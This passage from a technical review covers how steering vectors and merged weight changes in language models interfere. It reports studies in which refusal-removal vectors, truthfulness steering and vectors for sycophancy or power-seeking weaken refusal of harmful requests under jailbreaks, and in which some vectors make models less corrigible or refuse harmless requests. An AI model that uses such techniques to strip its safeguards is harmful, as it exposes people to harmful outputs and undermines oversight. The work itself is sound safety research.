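Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran an early systematic test in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat for five behaviours: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, political sycophancy, wealth-seeking and myopia (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later). Each test question had two possible answers, and the score was the share of answers that matched the behaviour.

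They combined the five vectors in eight ways. They took either the sum or the mean, weighted each vector by its best individual strength or left it unweighted, and then added or subtracted the result at one layer. Only myopia showed a substantial effect in the intended direction. No merged vector kept a substantial effect on wealth-seeking, and for immigration, addition usually lowered the score and subtraction raised it, the opposite of what was intended. Some combinations made the model give the same answer to almost every question. Four of the eight used the mean, which cut each vector to a fifth of its strength, so their weak effects are unsurprising, but this dilution cannot explain why the sums also did badly.

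The researchers then inserted the five vectors at five neighbouring layers, 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as well as when each vector was used alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and erratically. Sycophancy did not respond, but its vector had hardly worked alone either, so this result does not show whether the vectors interfered. At moderate strengths, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

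More recent results are not much more encouraging. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing styles, such as rhetorical questions, formal tone and the style of a podcast, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each style they chose the layer and strength that gave the most expression while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100. They then steered for two styles at once, using several methods of combination:

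| Method | Qwen: change in expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then sum | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers, full strength | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Mean of the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Mean of unit vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Mean of unit vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

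The changes are in points on a 100-point scale, relative to steering for one style alone. Every method lost at least 15 points. In terms of the four-score design, this loss is the sum of the other vector's side effect and the interaction, and the table does not show how much each contributes.

Much of the incoherence probably comes from the tuning procedure. It favoured the strongest vector that still left the model's output coherent, so adding two such vectors at full strength would often make the output incoherent. The methods in the first three rows are also less distinct than they look. When two styles had different best layers, all three methods did the same thing, inserting each vector at its own layer.

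Removing the overlap keeps one vector whole but reduces the push along the other, compared with a plain sum. The method keeps $a$ and replaces $b$ with $b - ca$, which is perpendicular to $a$. The combined push is then exactly 1 along $a$ and $1 + c - c^2$ along $b$. When the cosine $c$ is −0.45, the push along $b$ is 0.35, whereas a plain sum would have given 0.55. The method fully protects one trait at the other's expense, so the result depends on which vector is kept whole, which is a kind of order sensitivity.

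Subbiah and colleagues also added up to four vectors at once while the model wrote summaries and emails. With four, most methods produced no net expression of the requested styles, or a negative score. Text steered with the mean of unit vectors stayed coherent, and even became more so as they added vectors. This coherence is less impressive because the researchers held the overall strength fixed at about twice the length of a typical vector, so each style got about one vector's worth of steering in a pair and half that in a group of four. They acknowledge that the strength probably needs to increase with the number of traits, which means retuning it for every new combination.

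### Language, refusal and brevity

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result with larger models and fewer attributes in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They combined vectors for the language of the answer, fewer refusals and brevity in Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion. Their score was the harmonic mean of success on each target and the relevance of the answer, so a low value on any one of these reduced the score sharply. As a baseline, they prompted the models for the same attributes in words.

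Steering for language and reduced refusal together beat the written instructions on average in all four models. Steering for language and brevity together generally did worse than the instructions, and its results varied more between languages. Steering for all three beat the instructions in every model.

The comparison with instructions does not show that one pair of vectors combines well and the other interferes, because the baseline was stronger on one task than on the other. Chat models readily follow an instruction to answer briefly in German, so steering could lose to the baseline on that task without any interference. The same models are trained to decline harmful requests and often still declined when instructed not to, so steering could beat the baseline there despite serious interference.

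Measuring interference requires comparing the combined vectors with each vector alone. Kang and colleagues compare the combined scores with those for language steering alone, and report that adding the refusal vector lowered the score for German and Russian in Qwen2.5-32B. But these scores are not quite comparable, because the combined score averages in an extra target. Suppose a language vector alone scores 0.9 for language and 0.9 for relevance, giving a harmonic mean of 0.90. If a brevity vector is added that scores 0.6 on its own target and leaves the other two scores unchanged, the harmonic mean falls to 0.77, although neither vector has weakened the other. Separate scores for each target, with and without the other vector, would show whether the vectors interfere.

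### Whether separate layers help

Van der Weij and colleagues concluded that inserting vectors at separate layers was more promising than merging them, and Kang and colleagues credit much of their success to inserting each vector at its own best layer. Subbiah and colleagues found that inserting vectors at separate layers produced some of the least coherent text, but this conflicts less with the other two findings than it seems to.

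In the experiments by Subbiah and colleagues, the vectors added at separate layers were at full strength, while the alternative that kept the text coherent used their average. Stronger steering produces stronger traits and worse text, whichever layers receive the vectors. The same difference in strength favours separate layers when the score measures only traits. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) compared an averaged vector with vectors at fixed separate layers for seven undesirable traits, in groups of four and three. In Llama-3.1-8B, separate layers gave stronger control in 11 of 14 cases. However, averaging had cut each vector to a quarter or a third of its strength, which would produce roughly this result. In Mistral-7B, separate layers did better in only 6 of 14 cases, even though their vectors were stronger.

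Kang and colleagues did not include a merged condition for the pairs. In their three-attribute test, they added the refusal and brevity vectors to the same layer in every model, so the success of that combination cannot show that vectors need separate layers.

Adding vectors at separate layers may also not keep them from interfering. A vector added at layer 11 is still largely present in the residual stream when another is added at layer 15, so the two can still partly cancel. Ghasemi and colleagues add that the angles between vectors change with depth. The vectors for the same two tones can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so the choice of layer affects how they interfere. A decisive test would add the same vectors at the same strengths, once at a single layer and once across several layers, and measure both traits and coherence. Van der Weij and colleagues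 came closest to this test when they summed vectors, using one model from 2023.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

A plain steering vector affects every token equally, including words that have nothing to do with the trait. MAT-Steer, a method from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, reduces conflict by making most of the vectors inactive most of the time. Each attribute $t$ has a vector $\theta_t$ and a gate, a small trained function that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every activation $h$:

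$$G_t(h) = \sigma(w_t h + b_t), \qquad h \;\to\; h + \sum_t G_t(h)\,\theta_t.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and training fits $w_t$, $b_t$ and $\theta_t$ while the model's own weights stay fixed. The main objective makes the steered activations from bad answers resemble the activations from good ones. One penalty discourages the gates from opening on good answers. A sparsity penalty keeps most gates near zero on bad answers too, so that few vectors act on the same token. An orthogonality penalty pushes the cosines between vectors towards zero. A last step rescales each steered activation to its original length, so that adding several vectors does not make it larger.

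Steering Llama-3.1-8B for truthfulness, lower toxicity and lower bias together raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on the truthfulness benchmark, from 48.1% to 57.6% on the toxicity benchmark and from 51.8% to 60.3% on the bias benchmark. The highest scores that any competing steering method reached on each benchmark were 58.6%, 54.7% and 58.1%, respectively. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on toxic text, while the other gates averaged 0.14. All the gates stayed low on neutral text.

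When components were removed one at a time, accuracy on the truthfulness benchmark fell most, by 4.6 points, without the penalty that protects good answers. It fell by 3.9 points without the sparsity penalty and by 2.3 without the orthogonality penalty. Tuning gave the sparsity penalty a weight of 0.9 and the orthogonality penalty only 0.1. Limiting where the vectors act seems to have helped more than making them perpendicular, at least for truthfulness.

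Other researchers have had less success with the method. When Ghasemi and colleagues used MAT-Steer on Llama-3.1-8B to induce pairs of personality traits such as deception and empathy, the average trait score rose only from 1.42 to 1.51 out of 10. In another of their tests, which aimed for more helpful and less verbose answers, it made answers slightly less helpful and more verbose. These results may understate what MAT-Steer can do, because Ghasemi and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, on traits for which Nguyen and colleagues had not designed it. But they do suggest that the gates need fresh tuning for each new set of attributes.

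### Rotating instead of adding

The competing method, ORBIT, needs no gradient training. It turns the activation towards the desired traits without lengthening it, in five steps.

1. For each trait, take the usual difference between average activations, plus one further direction that captures how individual examples vary. Combine these directions for all the traits into one small subspace.
2. For each token, measure how far the activation $h$ points along each trait's unit vector $b_k$. If it already points the right way, leave that trait alone. Otherwise, set a gate $g_k = \max(0, -h \cdot b_k)$, so that tokens pointing further in the wrong direction get more correction.
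3. Add the trait vectors, weighted by their gates, and rescale the sum to length 1. This is the target direction.
4. Split the activation into the part inside the subspace and the part outside it. Turn the inside part to face the target, keeping its length.
5. Put the two parts back together.

An optional boost then adds a further push along the traits with open gates.

Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with plain summed vectors on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five tones and five personality traits, alone and in every combination of two or three. ORBIT scored higher in 16 of 18 comparisons, and both exceptions involved three tones at once. The gains over the unsteered Llama-3.2-3B, on a 10-point scale, show how well each method survives stacking:

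| Targets and method | One attribute | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits, summed vectors | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Traits, ORBIT | 2.56 | 2.27 | 1.83 |
| Tones, summed vectors | 1.95 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Tones, ORBIT | 2.31 | 0.88 | 0.57 |

For personality traits, ORBIT kept about 70% of its gain when the number of targets rose from one to three, while summed vectors kept about a third. For tones, ORBIT kept only a quarter of its gain. With three tones, the tone that benefited least scored about a point lower than with no steering, under either method. These comparisons are rough, because the unsteered model's score for tones also rose, from 3.80 with one target to 5.22 with three. Averaged over all combinations of the same five tones, that score should have stayed the same. Perhaps the judge model scores a tone differently when it has to rate several together.

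Tones remain difficult to combine because the target in step 3 is still a sum of directions. If two traits have a cosine of −0.45 and equally open gates, the target has a cosine of only 0.52 with each of them, compared with 0.71 for perpendicular traits. Rotation stops the activation from growing but cannot align it closely with both of two opposing directions. For the concise and expert pair, ORBIT raised the average of the two scores from 6.63 to 7.03, while averaging two separate rotations reached 6.91.

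Much of ORBIT's strength also comes from ordinary addition. Across pairs of traits in Qwen2.5-7B, the score was about 1.7 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the additive boost at its standard setting. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.12 but lowered coherence from 82 to 57.

Unlike adding steering vectors, rotating for one trait after another gives results that depend on the order. Rotating for empathy and then for sycophancy left both scores almost exactly where they had started. In the reverse order, empathy rose from 6.75 to 7.31 and sycophancy barely moved. ORBIT avoids this order sensitivity by making one joint rotation.

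### Choosing layers during generation

Wicaksana and colleagues' method, SYNC, also steers traits at separate layers, but it chooses the layers again for every token. While the model processes the prompt, SYNC adds the average of all the trait vectors at every layer. Once the model starts generating text, SYNC computes the cosine between each layer's activation and each trait's vector, averaged over the last 32 tokens. It subtracts the usual value for that layer and trait, then the corresponding figure for the competing traits. SYNC assigns each trait to the layer where this margin is largest, unless a trait with a larger margin has already taken that layer, and adds the trait's own vector there at full strength.

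The researchers measured control by the slope of a five-point trait score against steering strength. For power-seeking in Llama-3.1-8B, with vectors made by subtracting averages, the slope was 0.026 for a merged vector, 0.216 for fixed separate layers and 0.365 for SYNC. Across the full range of strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, these slopes correspond to changes of 0.08, 0.65 and 1.10 points. SYNC had the steepest slope in 21 of 28 cases, and in 15 of those its lead over both alternatives was statistically significant. It did badly on sycophancy in Mistral-7B, where its slope with one set of vectors was −0.014, compared with 0.299 for fixed layers.

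Choosing layers token by token accounts for little of the improvement. Wicaksana and colleagues also tested a version that steers the prompt in the same way but keeps the layers fixed during writing, and it achieved most of the improvement. Its gain was significant in three of four settings, while choosing layers token by token added a significant gain in control in only one. The prompt phase also involves a lot of steering. In a 32-layer model with four traits, it adds each trait's vector 32 times at a quarter strength, which totals eight times the amount from a single full-strength insertion. The scoring rubrics cover only the seven traits, so they don't measure how this affects coherence.

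### Training a token that means "and"

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) steer with trained input tokens instead of vectors in the residual stream. A user can append these tokens to a prompt like words. They first train one token per behaviour, such as answering in French or in fewer than 50 words. The model receives the same question twice, once with a written instruction and once with the new token in its place, and training adjusts only the token's vector until the two outputs match. The researchers then freeze these tokens and train an "and" token, placed between two behaviour tokens, to reproduce the model's response to both written instructions together.

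The "and" token also worked on behaviours it had not been trained on. On Qwen3-8B, answers met both constraints in 76.9% of tests with unfamiliar pairs, against 71.8% for written instructions. With unfamiliar groups of three, answers met all the constraints in 59.5% of tests, against 54.0% for instructions, although the token had been trained only on pairs. Placing the behaviour tokens side by side without the "and" token gave only 62.1% for pairs and 33.2% for groups of three. On Llama models, the tokens did not outperform instructions, but using both together beat either alone. With Llama 3 8B, the combination met all three constraints in 52.9% of tests, against 40.2% for instructions.

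Summed steering vectors met both constraints in less than 2% of tests. This is poor evidence of interference, because steering vectors are much worse than instructions at imposing even one such constraint. They shift a model's tendencies rather than enforce hard rules such as an exact word count or title case. Radevski and colleagues chose constraints that a program can check, which avoids the uncertainty of judge models but leaves honesty, sycophancy and refusal untested.

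Vectors have the same sum in any order, but tokens have positions, so their order can matter. For pairs of behaviours on Qwen3-8B, accuracy differed by an average of 5.3 percentage points between the better and worse orders. For groups of three, the gap between the best and worst orders was 25.5 points, compared with 18.1 for written instructions.

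## Steering one property and shifting another

A steering vector usually changes more than the property it targets. In a stack, these side effects change the properties that the other interventions protect. In the invented case above, intervention A raised honesty by 15 points and B lowered it by 2. A 2-point loss is easy to accept, but five interventions that each lowered honesty by 2 points would cancel two-thirds of A's benefit, even if none of them interacted.

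Adding a single steering vector to a chat model combines two interventions, because the developer has already trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A vector that makes the model refuse less often undoes part of that training. Researchers have mostly tested such vectors one at a time, so they have measured side effects rather than interactions between vectors. A team can still use the results to rule out some vectors before combining any.

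### Side effects across nine areas of behaviour

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each vector had one of five aims: to remove refusal, to reduce one of two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text or inventing facts), or to reduce one of two kinds of bias (stereotyped answers or agreement with toxic statements). They then used 18 datasets to score the steered model in nine areas, which they call perspectives. Five of these were the targets themselves. The other four were:

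- social behaviours: sycophancy, favouring particular brands, posing as human and prolonging conversations
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity: avoiding common misconceptions, and rewording a user's opinion without quietly changing it
- normative judgment: moral dilemmas and political statements

Their entanglement score summarises how far the untargeted scores moved. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ without steering and $P$ is the set of datasets outside the targeted area, then

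$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}.$$

Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out, and it gives large changes more weight. If one of ten scores falls by 30 points and the other nine stay the same, entanglement is about 9.5 points, the same as if all ten had moved by that amount.

The table gives the average entanglement in points, across models and methods. It leaves out the political questions, which have no correct answer.

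| Area affected | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Normative judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The extremes were much larger than these averages. Social behaviours worsened by up to 76%, and removing refusal lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers left in Gemma and right in Llama, with shifts ranging from 28% left to 25% right. Reasoning drifted by less than 2% on average, so a team that checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed nearly all of these changes.

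Because the entanglement score ignores the direction of a change, Siu and colleagues also separated harmful changes from beneficial ones. Harmful changes accounted for 84% of the squared drift. The main exception was the effect on epistemic integrity of removing refusal, where improvements accounted for 70% of the squared drift. This hints that refusal and truthfulness may conflict, at least in some models.

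Siu and colleagues tested only the removal of refusal, which is an attack on the model. They did not try to strengthen refusal, because adding the refusal direction is known to make models refuse everything, and the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. Removing refusal made models more sycophantic, but this does not show that strengthening it would make them less sycophantic.

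The averages also include many vectors that hardly worked. Only two of the five methods greatly reduced refusal; with the other three, compliance on the validation prompts stayed below 7% in every model. Bias vectors closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score. A vector that barely affects its target often has small side effects too, so the table probably understates the side effects of vectors strong enough to be useful.

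In an extra test that resembles what a developer might do, steering Llama towards better moral judgment raised its score by up to 21%. With two of the methods, the model also contradicted supplied texts less often, but it invented more facts and became more biased on both measures. If another intervention on the same model were meant to reduce bias, the morality vector would work against it.

### Steering only on relevant prompts

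Conditional steering is meant to prevent side effects by applying the steering vector only when it's needed. Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Bruce Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the prompt's activations with a condition vector before the model answers, and applies the steering vector only if their cosine similarity passes a threshold. CAST makes this decision once for the whole prompt, while MAT-Steer, described earlier, makes a similar one for every token.

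Siu and colleagues compared three settings. The standard setting rejected any steering vector that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions (a KL divergence above 0.1). The second setting dropped this filter, which made steering more effective against refusal and hallucination but often more than doubled entanglement. The third setting replaced the filter with the CAST gate.

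The gate worked best for refusal, where it matched the effectiveness of the unfiltered vectors with side effects close to those of the filtered ones. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three settings and added only a little entanglement. It did worse for bias. Siu and colleagues say the gate opens too often there because bias questions resemble ordinary instructions. This explanation does not fit all of their data, since the gates in Llama separated implicit-bias questions from ordinary instructions almost perfectly (F1 scores of 0.96 or higher). Perhaps the gates opened on other multiple-choice questions, which look more like the bias questions than ordinary instructions do.

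The gate also failed when the researchers steered Llama to stop contradicting supplied texts. The model still refused fewer harmful requests, became much more biased and did worse on moral dilemmas. This matters for stacks because a gate only controls when a vector acts. If a prompt is both a factual question and a harmful request, a truthfulness gate may open on it, and the vector then weakens refusal as much as it would without a gate.

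Other methods adjust the vector's strength instead of switching it on and off. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested methods that account for how far each activation already extends along the steering direction. When a malicious system prompt had made Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B dishonest, these methods restored honesty about as well as a uniform vector and preserved general abilities better. They also avoided the repetition that built up over long conversations under uniform steering.

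### More truthful, less likely to refuse

Siu and colleagues found that hallucination steering had only small effects on refusal in their standard setting. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, steered harder, working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found very large effects. Two published methods for making models more truthful raised the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, but also made it comply with more harmful requests.

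To study the trade-off at different strengths, the researchers trained a rank-1 LoRA correction on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which writes a single direction into the residual stream. Adding this direction makes answers less truthful, and subtracting it makes them more truthful. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from two sets, AdvBench and StrongReject, that received an unsafe answer.

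| Strength towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench compliance | StrongReject compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (less truthful) | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Up to a steering strength of 2, the model's refusal rate fell only slightly, but its truthfulness rose by only about one point. At a strength of 3, truthfulness rose by 6 points, but the model complied with more than a quarter of the AdvBench requests. None of the strengths tested raised truthfulness substantially with only a small drop in refusal.

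A curve this steep makes it dangerous to combine interventions. Suppose two interventions each push the model two units along this direction. Either one alone raises AdvBench compliance from 0.8% to 2.2%, so a team that tested them separately would probably accept both. Together they push the model four units, where the measured rate is 68.7%. If the effects were additive, the rate would be 3.6%, so the interaction is 65 points.

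General damage to the model might explain part of the loss of refusal. Strong steering can push activations far outside their normal range, and refusal may be one of the first behaviours to fail. Some of the steered answers begin with malformed words such as "I'm't", and Mahmoud and colleagues do not report a general ability score at each steering strength. But accuracy on TruthfulQA kept rising as refusal collapsed, and an incoherent model would not produce many answers that a classifier judges harmful. A general collapse therefore seems unlikely, but steering this strong might still damage refusal whatever its direction. Researchers could test this by pushing the activations equally far in random directions and checking whether refusal also fails.

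Mahmoud and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, based on attention heads. Each attention module contains several heads, which work separately. The researchers silenced one head $h$ at a time and calculated

$$C_h = \left[\log P(\text{wrong}) - \log P_{-h}(\text{wrong})\right] - \left[\log P(\text{right}) - \log P_{-h}(\text{right})\right],$$

where $P_{-h}$ is the probability of an answer with the head silenced. A positive $C_h$ means that the head supports the wrong answer more than the right one. They did the same with refusals and harmful answers in place of right and wrong ones, and found that many of the same heads were important in both tests. Steering towards truthfulness weakened these heads. When the researchers altered the 20 most important shared heads directly, the model complied with many more harmful requests.

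The design of the tests weakens the evidence from this overlap. Both tests asked the model to choose between options A and B, so heads that help pick a letter could rank highly in both. The refusal test also used prompts on which the truthfulness steering had already broken refusal. The experiment on the 20 heads is good evidence that they contribute to refusal, although it compared the altered model with the untouched one instead of with a model that had 20 other heads altered. It did not test whether the same heads affect truthfulness.

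Their remedy protects refusal while a developer fine-tunes the model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The researchers picked out features linked to refusal and discarded those also linked to hallucination. At each training step, they removed from the gradient $g$ (the proposed change to the weights) the part that lay in the space $S$ spanned by the remaining features:

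$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_S(g).$$

They tested this by fine-tuning the model on commonsense questions. Ordinary LoRA training raised AdvBench compliance from 0.8% to 2.9%, while compliance with the protected version was 0.6%. When harmful examples made up 10% of the training data, compliance reached 55% with ordinary LoRA and 4% with protection. It was 40% when randomly chosen features were protected instead, so the choice of features mattered. Average accuracy on seven ordinary benchmarks was only one or two points lower with protection than with ordinary LoRA.

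This is a good result for fine-tuning, but it does not remove the trade-off in the dose table. The researchers did not apply the protection to the truthfulness direction. The protected model scored 36.5% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, compared with 34.8% for the original model, a much smaller gain than strong steering produced on their other test.

### Vectors that have nothing to do with refusal

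Truthfulness might conflict with refusal, since refusing a question means withholding an answer. Vectors with no obvious connection to harm can also weaken refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that a vector for complying with ordinary requests made models refuse fewer harmful ones. A vector for writing answers in JSON, a data format, had the same effect to a lesser degree.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict which vectors would do this. They tested six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on harmful requests, both plain and with simple jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). Steering typically changed compliance with plain requests by less than 15 points, but some vectors raised compliance by more than 30 points when jailbreaks were used.

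Whether a vector made the models comply more or less depended on its angle to the refusal direction. Vectors for sycophancy and self-awareness pointed partly away from the refusal direction and made the models comply more, while vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AI systems pointed partly towards it and made them comply less. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many harmless requests.

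In five of the six models, cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how vectors affected compliance under one jailbreak. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear relationship. The relationship grew steeper with size among the other Qwen models, which Li and colleagues interpret as greater sensitivity in larger models. It may also have grown steeper because larger models can have larger activations. Li and colleagues did not rescale the vectors to a common length, so the same nominal strength may have changed activations more in larger models.

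Li and colleagues removed the overlap with the refusal direction from steering vectors, and the average change in compliance shrank by only 11–25%, depending on the model. So cosine similarity predicts this change very well, but the overlap it measures causes only a modest part of it. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed component. In either case, the similarity would be a sign of a broader overlap.

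### Removing the part of a vector that weakens refusal

In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, two of the same researchers, Li and Kasneci (2026), introduce a method that learns which direction to remove instead of assuming that it is the known refusal direction. They call it CAST, for "constrained ablation for safe steering", but it is unrelated to the conditional steering method of the same name.

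They built vectors for corrigibility (willingness to let developers change the model), power-seeking and self-awareness, and tested each on plain harmful requests and under six kinds of jailbreak. The table shows average compliance, in per cent, over the three vectors and seven settings.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.5 | 24.5 | 9.0 |
| Original vector | 12.5 | 35.0 | 26.8 |
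| Known refusal direction removed | 10.8 | 33.6 | 18.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 2.3 | 15.7 | 7.5 |

Results differed greatly between settings, which the averages don't show. In Llama, the highest compliance rate across combinations of vector and jailbreak was 51% with the original vector. Removing the known refusal direction did not lower this maximum, but removing the learned direction lowered it to 8%.

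The method starts with a steering vector $v$ and looks for a direction $\hat r$ of length 1 to take out of it:

$$v^* = v - (\hat r \cdot v)\,\hat r.$$

It then rescales $v^*$ to the original length of $v$. Three quantities guide the search:

1. The safety loss measures how much less likely the steered model is than the unsteered one to use words typical of refusals when it receives a harmful request.
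2. The effect loss measures how far the outputs with $v^*$ differ from those with $v$ on prompts about the target behaviour.
3. The false-refusal loss measures how much more likely the steered model is to use refusal words on harmless requests.

The search minimises the first while keeping the other two within limits $\varepsilon_e$ and $\varepsilon_f$. To do this, it combines them into

$$L_{\mathrm{safety}} + \lambda_e\,(L_{\mathrm{effect}} - \varepsilon_e) + \lambda_f\,(L_{\mathrm{false}} - \varepsilon_f)$$

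and adjusts $\hat r$ by gradient descent to lower the total. After each step, the weight $\lambda$ on a limit rises if $v^*$ exceeds that limit and falls, but never below zero, if $v^*$ is within it. The researchers therefore only have to choose the limits. They set $\varepsilon_f$ to zero, so that the method should not make the model refuse more harmless requests than before.

Both limits were necessary. Without the limit on false refusals, the corrigibility vector raised Llama's false refusal rate by 13 points. Without the limit on the effect, the vector made the model less corrigible than it was without steering. Without either limit, false refusals rose by 50 points. With both, the edited vectors had on average 88% of the original effect in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly over 100% in the other two models. False refusals of ordinary requests did not rise noticeably. On borderline requests, such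 as harmless questions that sound dangerous, the false refusal rate was at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate.

These experiments also show that the corrigibility vector's damage to Llama's general abilities cannot have caused most of the loss of refusal. At normal strength, the vector raised compliance with plain harmful requests by 16.1 points and lowered the model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 6.8. After the learned direction was removed, compliance was only 0.3 points above the unsteered rate, but the mathematics score was still down by 6.7.

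The unwanted effect of these vectors grew quickly with strength, as it did for truthfulness. Averaged over the three original vectors, Llama's compliance with plain requests rose by 0.4 points at half strength, 8.0 at full strength and 24.4 at one and a half times full strength. Removing the learned direction reduced the rise at the highest strength to 2.9 points.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that weakens refusal is largely separable from the part that produces the intended behaviour. The results support this for practical purposes, but the edit seems to do more than delete a harmful part. Deletion alone should return compliance to its unsteered level, but in Qwen2.5-7B compliance fell well below that level, whether the researchers added or subtracted the edited vector. This side effect is welcome, and the safety loss favours it, because the loss keeps falling as refusals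 become more likely than in the unsteered model.

Side effects also depend on whether a vector is added or subtracted. The published rates come from adding the vectors, but a team might want to subtract one, for example to make a model less power-seeking. Subtracting the original vectors mostly made both Qwen models refuse more. In Llama, subtracting them often also weakened refusal, so a team cannot assume that reversing a vector reverses its side effects.

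Each vector needs its own edit. The directions learned for different behaviours overlapped only partly, with cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. Li and Kasneci also tested a new sycophancy vector in Qwen2.5-7B, which barely made the model more sycophantic but raised average compliance by 10.6 points. Removing the average of the three directions from this vector reduced the rise to 4.7 points, while removing a direction learned for it brought compliance 5.5 points below the unsteered level. Learning a direction takes about 90 minutes on one GPU for models of this size. Li and Kasneci edited and tested each vector on its own, so a team that adds two edited vectors would still have to check refusals with both in place.

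## Adding and merging weight changes

Developers can also combine interventions by adding together the weight changes that each one produces. If a team has fine-tuned one copy of a model for honesty and another for harmlessness, merging the two gives a model that takes no more compute to run than either copy. But the effects of the combined change are hard to predict.

### Adding, scaling and negating task vectors

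Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced task arithmetic in 2022, added task vectors to give one model several skills and subtracted them to remove behaviours. For example, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic text and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

These operations work best between closely related models. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call a shared starting model the most important condition for merging. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance, so two fine-tuned copies of one model tend to stay in the same basin, a connected region of weight space where the loss is low. A shared start also keeps the hidden units in the same order. Two networks trained separately from scratch may compute the same function with their units in different orders,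 so averaging their weights would mix unrelated units.

Averaging two fine-tuned models is a special case of task arithmetic, because

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_A + \theta_B) = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_B.$$

Averaging two weight changes applies each at half the strength it has in their sum. As with steering vectors, comparing the average with the sum is therefore partly a comparison between two strengths.

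### Why a second task vector can harm the first

Suppose $\tau_A$ takes the weights to a minimum of property A's loss, at $\theta_A = \theta_0 + \tau_A$. Adding a second task vector moves the weights away from that minimum, and for a small move the new loss is approximately

$$L_A(\theta_A + \tau_B) \approx L_A(\theta_A) + \nabla L_A(\theta_A)^\top \tau_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\tau_B^\top H \tau_B.$$

The gradient $\nabla L_A$ is zero at a minimum, so only the last term remains. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the curvature along some direction is 100, a step of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss. If the curvature is 0.01, a step of 1 adds only 0.005. A long task vector can therefore do far less harm than a short one.

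Scaling $\tau_B$ down is attractive because its harm to A grows with the square of its strength. At half strength, $\tau_B$ does a quarter of the harm. If B's own loss is also quadratic and $\tau_B$ leads to its minimum, half of $\tau_B$ on its own still achieves three-quarters of the reduction in B's loss.

This harm is not necessarily an interaction in the sense defined earlier. If A's loss is quadratic over the whole region, the four scores (neither change, A, B and both) give

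$$I = \tau_A^\top H \tau_B.$$

When $I$ is zero, the whole increase is a side effect of B. When $I$ is positive, the two changes partly duplicate each other, so B alone raises A's loss less, and may even lower it, but this benefit disappears once A is applied. $I$ can be nonzero even when the two changes are perpendicular in the ordinary sense, because $H$ weights some directions far more than others.

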